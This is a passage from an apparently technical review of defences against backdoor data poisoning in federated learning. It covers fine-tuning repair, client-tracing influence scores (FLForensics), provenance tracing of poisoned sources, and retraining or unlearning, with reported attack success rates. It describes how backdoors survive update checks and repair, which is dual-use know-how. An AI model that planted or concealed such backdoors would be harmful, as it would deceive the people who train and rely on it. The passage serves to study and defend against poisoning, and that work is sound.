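Fine-tuning is also half of the defence that Fenaux and colleagues propose in *Hammer and Anvil*. The "anvil" is a check on updates, such as Krum, for backdoors that deviate strongly from benign updates, and the "hammer" is a repair for those that deviate only slightly. If the check stops every deviation above $\delta_1$ and the repair removes every deviation below $\delta_2$, an attacker can succeed only between $\delta_2$ and $\delta_1$, and this gap disappears if $\delta_2 \ge \delta_1$. Fenaux and colleagues offer this last condition as a conjecture supported by experiments.

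For the repair, the server fine-tunes the averaged model on its own clean samples, starting with a very high learning rate to dislodge the backdoor. In a federation this tended to destroy the model, so they also limit the size of each gradient. They tested the method on small colour photographs with 20 clients, against an attacker who sees all the honest updates before sending its own. These are the results for the three best combinations:

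| Check on updates | Malicious clients that broke the check alone | ASR with fine-tuning, 8 malicious clients | Clean accuracy with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 35.5% | 79.6% |

Multi-Metrics keeps the 30% of updates that are closest to the others by three measures of distance. Fenaux and colleagues call these combinations "undefeated", but they count a defence as broken only when the attack success rate reaches about 50%, and a trigger that works on a third of inputs is still a serious problem. The protection also lowered accuracy by five to ten percentage points, from 84.6% without any defence. Two malicious clients still defeated fine-tuning combined with a median-based rule.

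The three combinations kept the attack success rate at 4% or less against malicious clients that mainly trained on triggered pictures and did not adapt to the defence, even when eight of the 20 clients were malicious. This is the closest test to affected clients, and the result is encouraging for cases where they are a minority.

If most clients are affected, the argument for the check fails, as it does for other methods that treat the majority's updates as normal. The argument for the repair holds up better, because fine-tuning acts on the averaged model, where the number of affected clients matters only through the total push towards the backdoor. If eight of 20 clients each deviate by 1 in the same direction, the average moves by 0.4, and if all 20 do, it moves by 1. That is a larger push but the same kind of problem. Fine-tuning might still remove the backdoor, but it might not, since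 the push continues for many rounds. When Fenaux and colleagues used fine-tuning alone, it removed an ordinary backdoor from one malicious client but failed when the client had enlarged its updates. They didn't test it alone against many clients that trained normally, which is the test needed for upstream poisoning.

The repair also depends on the server's samples being clean. If the server took its 2,000 samples from a public dataset with 2% poison, about 40 would be poisoned. In 100 passes over the data, the model would train on poisoned samples about 4,000 times. The server uses clean accuracy to decide when to stop, which wouldn't reveal that the repair had planted a backdoor.

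### Tracing a wrong answer to clients

Once someone has found an input on which the trigger works, the server can ask which clients taught the model to respond to it. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, introduced a method for this called FLForensics. During training, the server saves the global model and every client's update at regular intervals. Later, given an input $x$ and the wrong label $y$, it computes an influence score for each client $k$:

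$$s_k = -\sum_t \alpha_t\, \nabla \ell(x,y;w_t)^{\top} \Delta_{k,t}$$

Here $t$ runs over the saved rounds in which the client took part, $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate, $w_t$ is the global model and $\Delta_{k,t}$ is the client's update. The loss $\ell$ is small when the model confidently gives the wrong label. Each term estimates how much the client's update alone would have reduced this loss, so a high score means the client's updates helped teach the model the wrong label.

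A clean client with many examples of label $y$ can also have a high $s_k$, because its updates make the model more likely to give that label to any input. The server therefore computes another score, $s'_k$, for a random input with the same label. A client that taught the model the backdoor has a high $s_k$ but a low $s'_k$, while a clean client with many examples of the label has a high score on both.

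The server then groups clients with similar pairs of scores and sets aside groups whose average $s_k$ isn't positive. It divides the total $s'_k$ of the remaining groups by their total $s_k$, and flags as poisoned every group whose ratio is no higher than this overall ratio. Suppose 20 poisoned clients each have $s_k = 10$ and $s'_k = 1$, and ten clean clients with many examples of the label each have 6 for both scores. The overall ratio is 80/260, or 0.31, so the server flags the poisoned group, whose ratio is 0.1, but not the clean group, whose ratio is 1.

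Jia and colleagues tested FLForensics against three attacks on five datasets, mostly with 100 clients, 20% of them malicious. It classified every client correctly in 11 of the 15 combinations and at least 95% of them in the others. When it used only $s_k$, it wrongly flagged 10% to 16% of the clean clients in most tests. When 40% of the clients were malicious, it still found 95% of the malicious clients and flagged no clean ones. It did worse when an attack had mostly failed, since there was then little effect to trace.

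An attacker controlled all the bad clients in these tests. In the default backdoor attack, however, they trained normally on their own samples plus copies with the trigger and didn't enlarge their updates, so they behaved like affected clients with a poison ratio of about 50%. For ordinary affected clients, the scores would have to remain distinct at much lower poison ratios, which the paper doesn't test.

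FLForensics doesn't require an honest majority, but it compares clients with one another. If all the clients held the same poison and formed one group, that group's ratio would equal the overall ratio, and the server would correctly blame all of them. If they formed two groups of equal size, with scores of 10 and 1 in the first and 10 and 3 in the second, the groups' ratios would be 0.1 and 0.3, and the overall ratio would be 0.2. The server would clear the second group, although its clients were affected too.

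The method also reduces privacy, because the server must keep individual updates that secure aggregation would hide. Storage is more manageable, with 150 saved rounds from 100 clients taking 15 gigabytes for a small image network.

### From the clients to the source

If the traced clients are honest, the trace identifies who holds the poisoned data without showing who poisoned it. Banning those clients would punish the victims and leave the source free to supply others. To find the source, the federation needs provenance records that show where each sample came from, which version it was and when the client obtained it.

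Suppose a trace names 20 clients out of 100, and the records show the following:

| Source | Traced clients that used it | Other clients that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 18 of 20 | 70 of 80 |
| Vendor A | 20 of 20 | 1 of 80 |
| Vendor B | 6 of 20 | 25 of 80 |

Vendor A is the most likely source of the poisoned data. The trace did not identify one client that used Vendor A. That client may have received a clean batch, or the trace may have missed it. The records need to name the original web page or supplier, not just the dataset.

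This comparison doesn't work if every client used the suspect source. The clients could then compare sources within their own data. The server would send them the gradient of the loss on the wrong answer at several saved rounds. Each client would measure how closely this gradient matches the average gradient of its samples from each source. In the linear model, at $w = 1$ and $v = 0$, the product of the two gradients is 0 for clean samples and 32 for poisoned ones. Real data would give a much less clear result, and nobody appears to have tested this procedure in a federation.

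Jia and colleagues also adapted Poison Forensics, a method that traces individual training samples in centralized training, and gave it access to all the clients' data. It classified 60% to 100% of clients correctly, depending on the test. They didn't report how many individual samples it identified correctly, which a client would need to know before deleting any.

### Removing the source's samples

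Once the source is known, removing its samples usually discards much less data than removing the traced clients. In the earlier example, a vendor's 250 poisoned samples were spread over 25 clients with 10,000 samples each. Excluding all 25 clients would discard 250,000 samples. If the vendor had supplied 1,000 samples to each client, deleting everything it supplied would discard only 25,000.

Deleting samples doesn't change a model that has already learned from them. The reliable remedy is to retrain from a model saved before the source entered the training data. With LoRA, that may mean discarding the small added matrices and keeping the original weights, if those weights are clean. A federation of ten companies could realistically repeat 100 rounds of training, but a federation of phones might not be able to because many of the original phones may no longer be available.

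Jia and colleagues retrained a model without the clients they had traced, although the trace had missed a tenth of the malicious ones. The attack success rate fell from 17.4% to 5.6%, and clean accuracy rose slightly. They suggest using an existing method, FedRecover, to reduce the work of retraining, but it was designed for removing whole clients. Saved updates are less useful when the clients stay and only some of their samples are removed, because each update mixes the effects of all the samples and the server can't subtract the effect of the vendor's samples.

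Machine unlearning is meant to avoid retraining by adjusting the model until it behaves as if it had never seen certain samples. In *Get Rid Of Your Trail*, Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos (2023) found that methods designed for central training removed backdoors poorly when applied directly in a federation, and warned that unlearning can erase ordinary knowledge. They studied attackers who want to remove their own backdoors to avoid detection. Because these attackers know the trigger exactly, unlearning would probably be harder for honest clients.

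If the clients can work out the trigger from the wrong answer, they can train the model further on inputs that contain the trigger, paired with correct answers, which takes less computation than retraining. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, this weakened a backdoor but didn't eliminate it. The clients can also search their data for the trigger, even without provenance records. If the same source planted another trigger that nobody has noticed, the further training would leave it in place, while retraining without the source would remove both.
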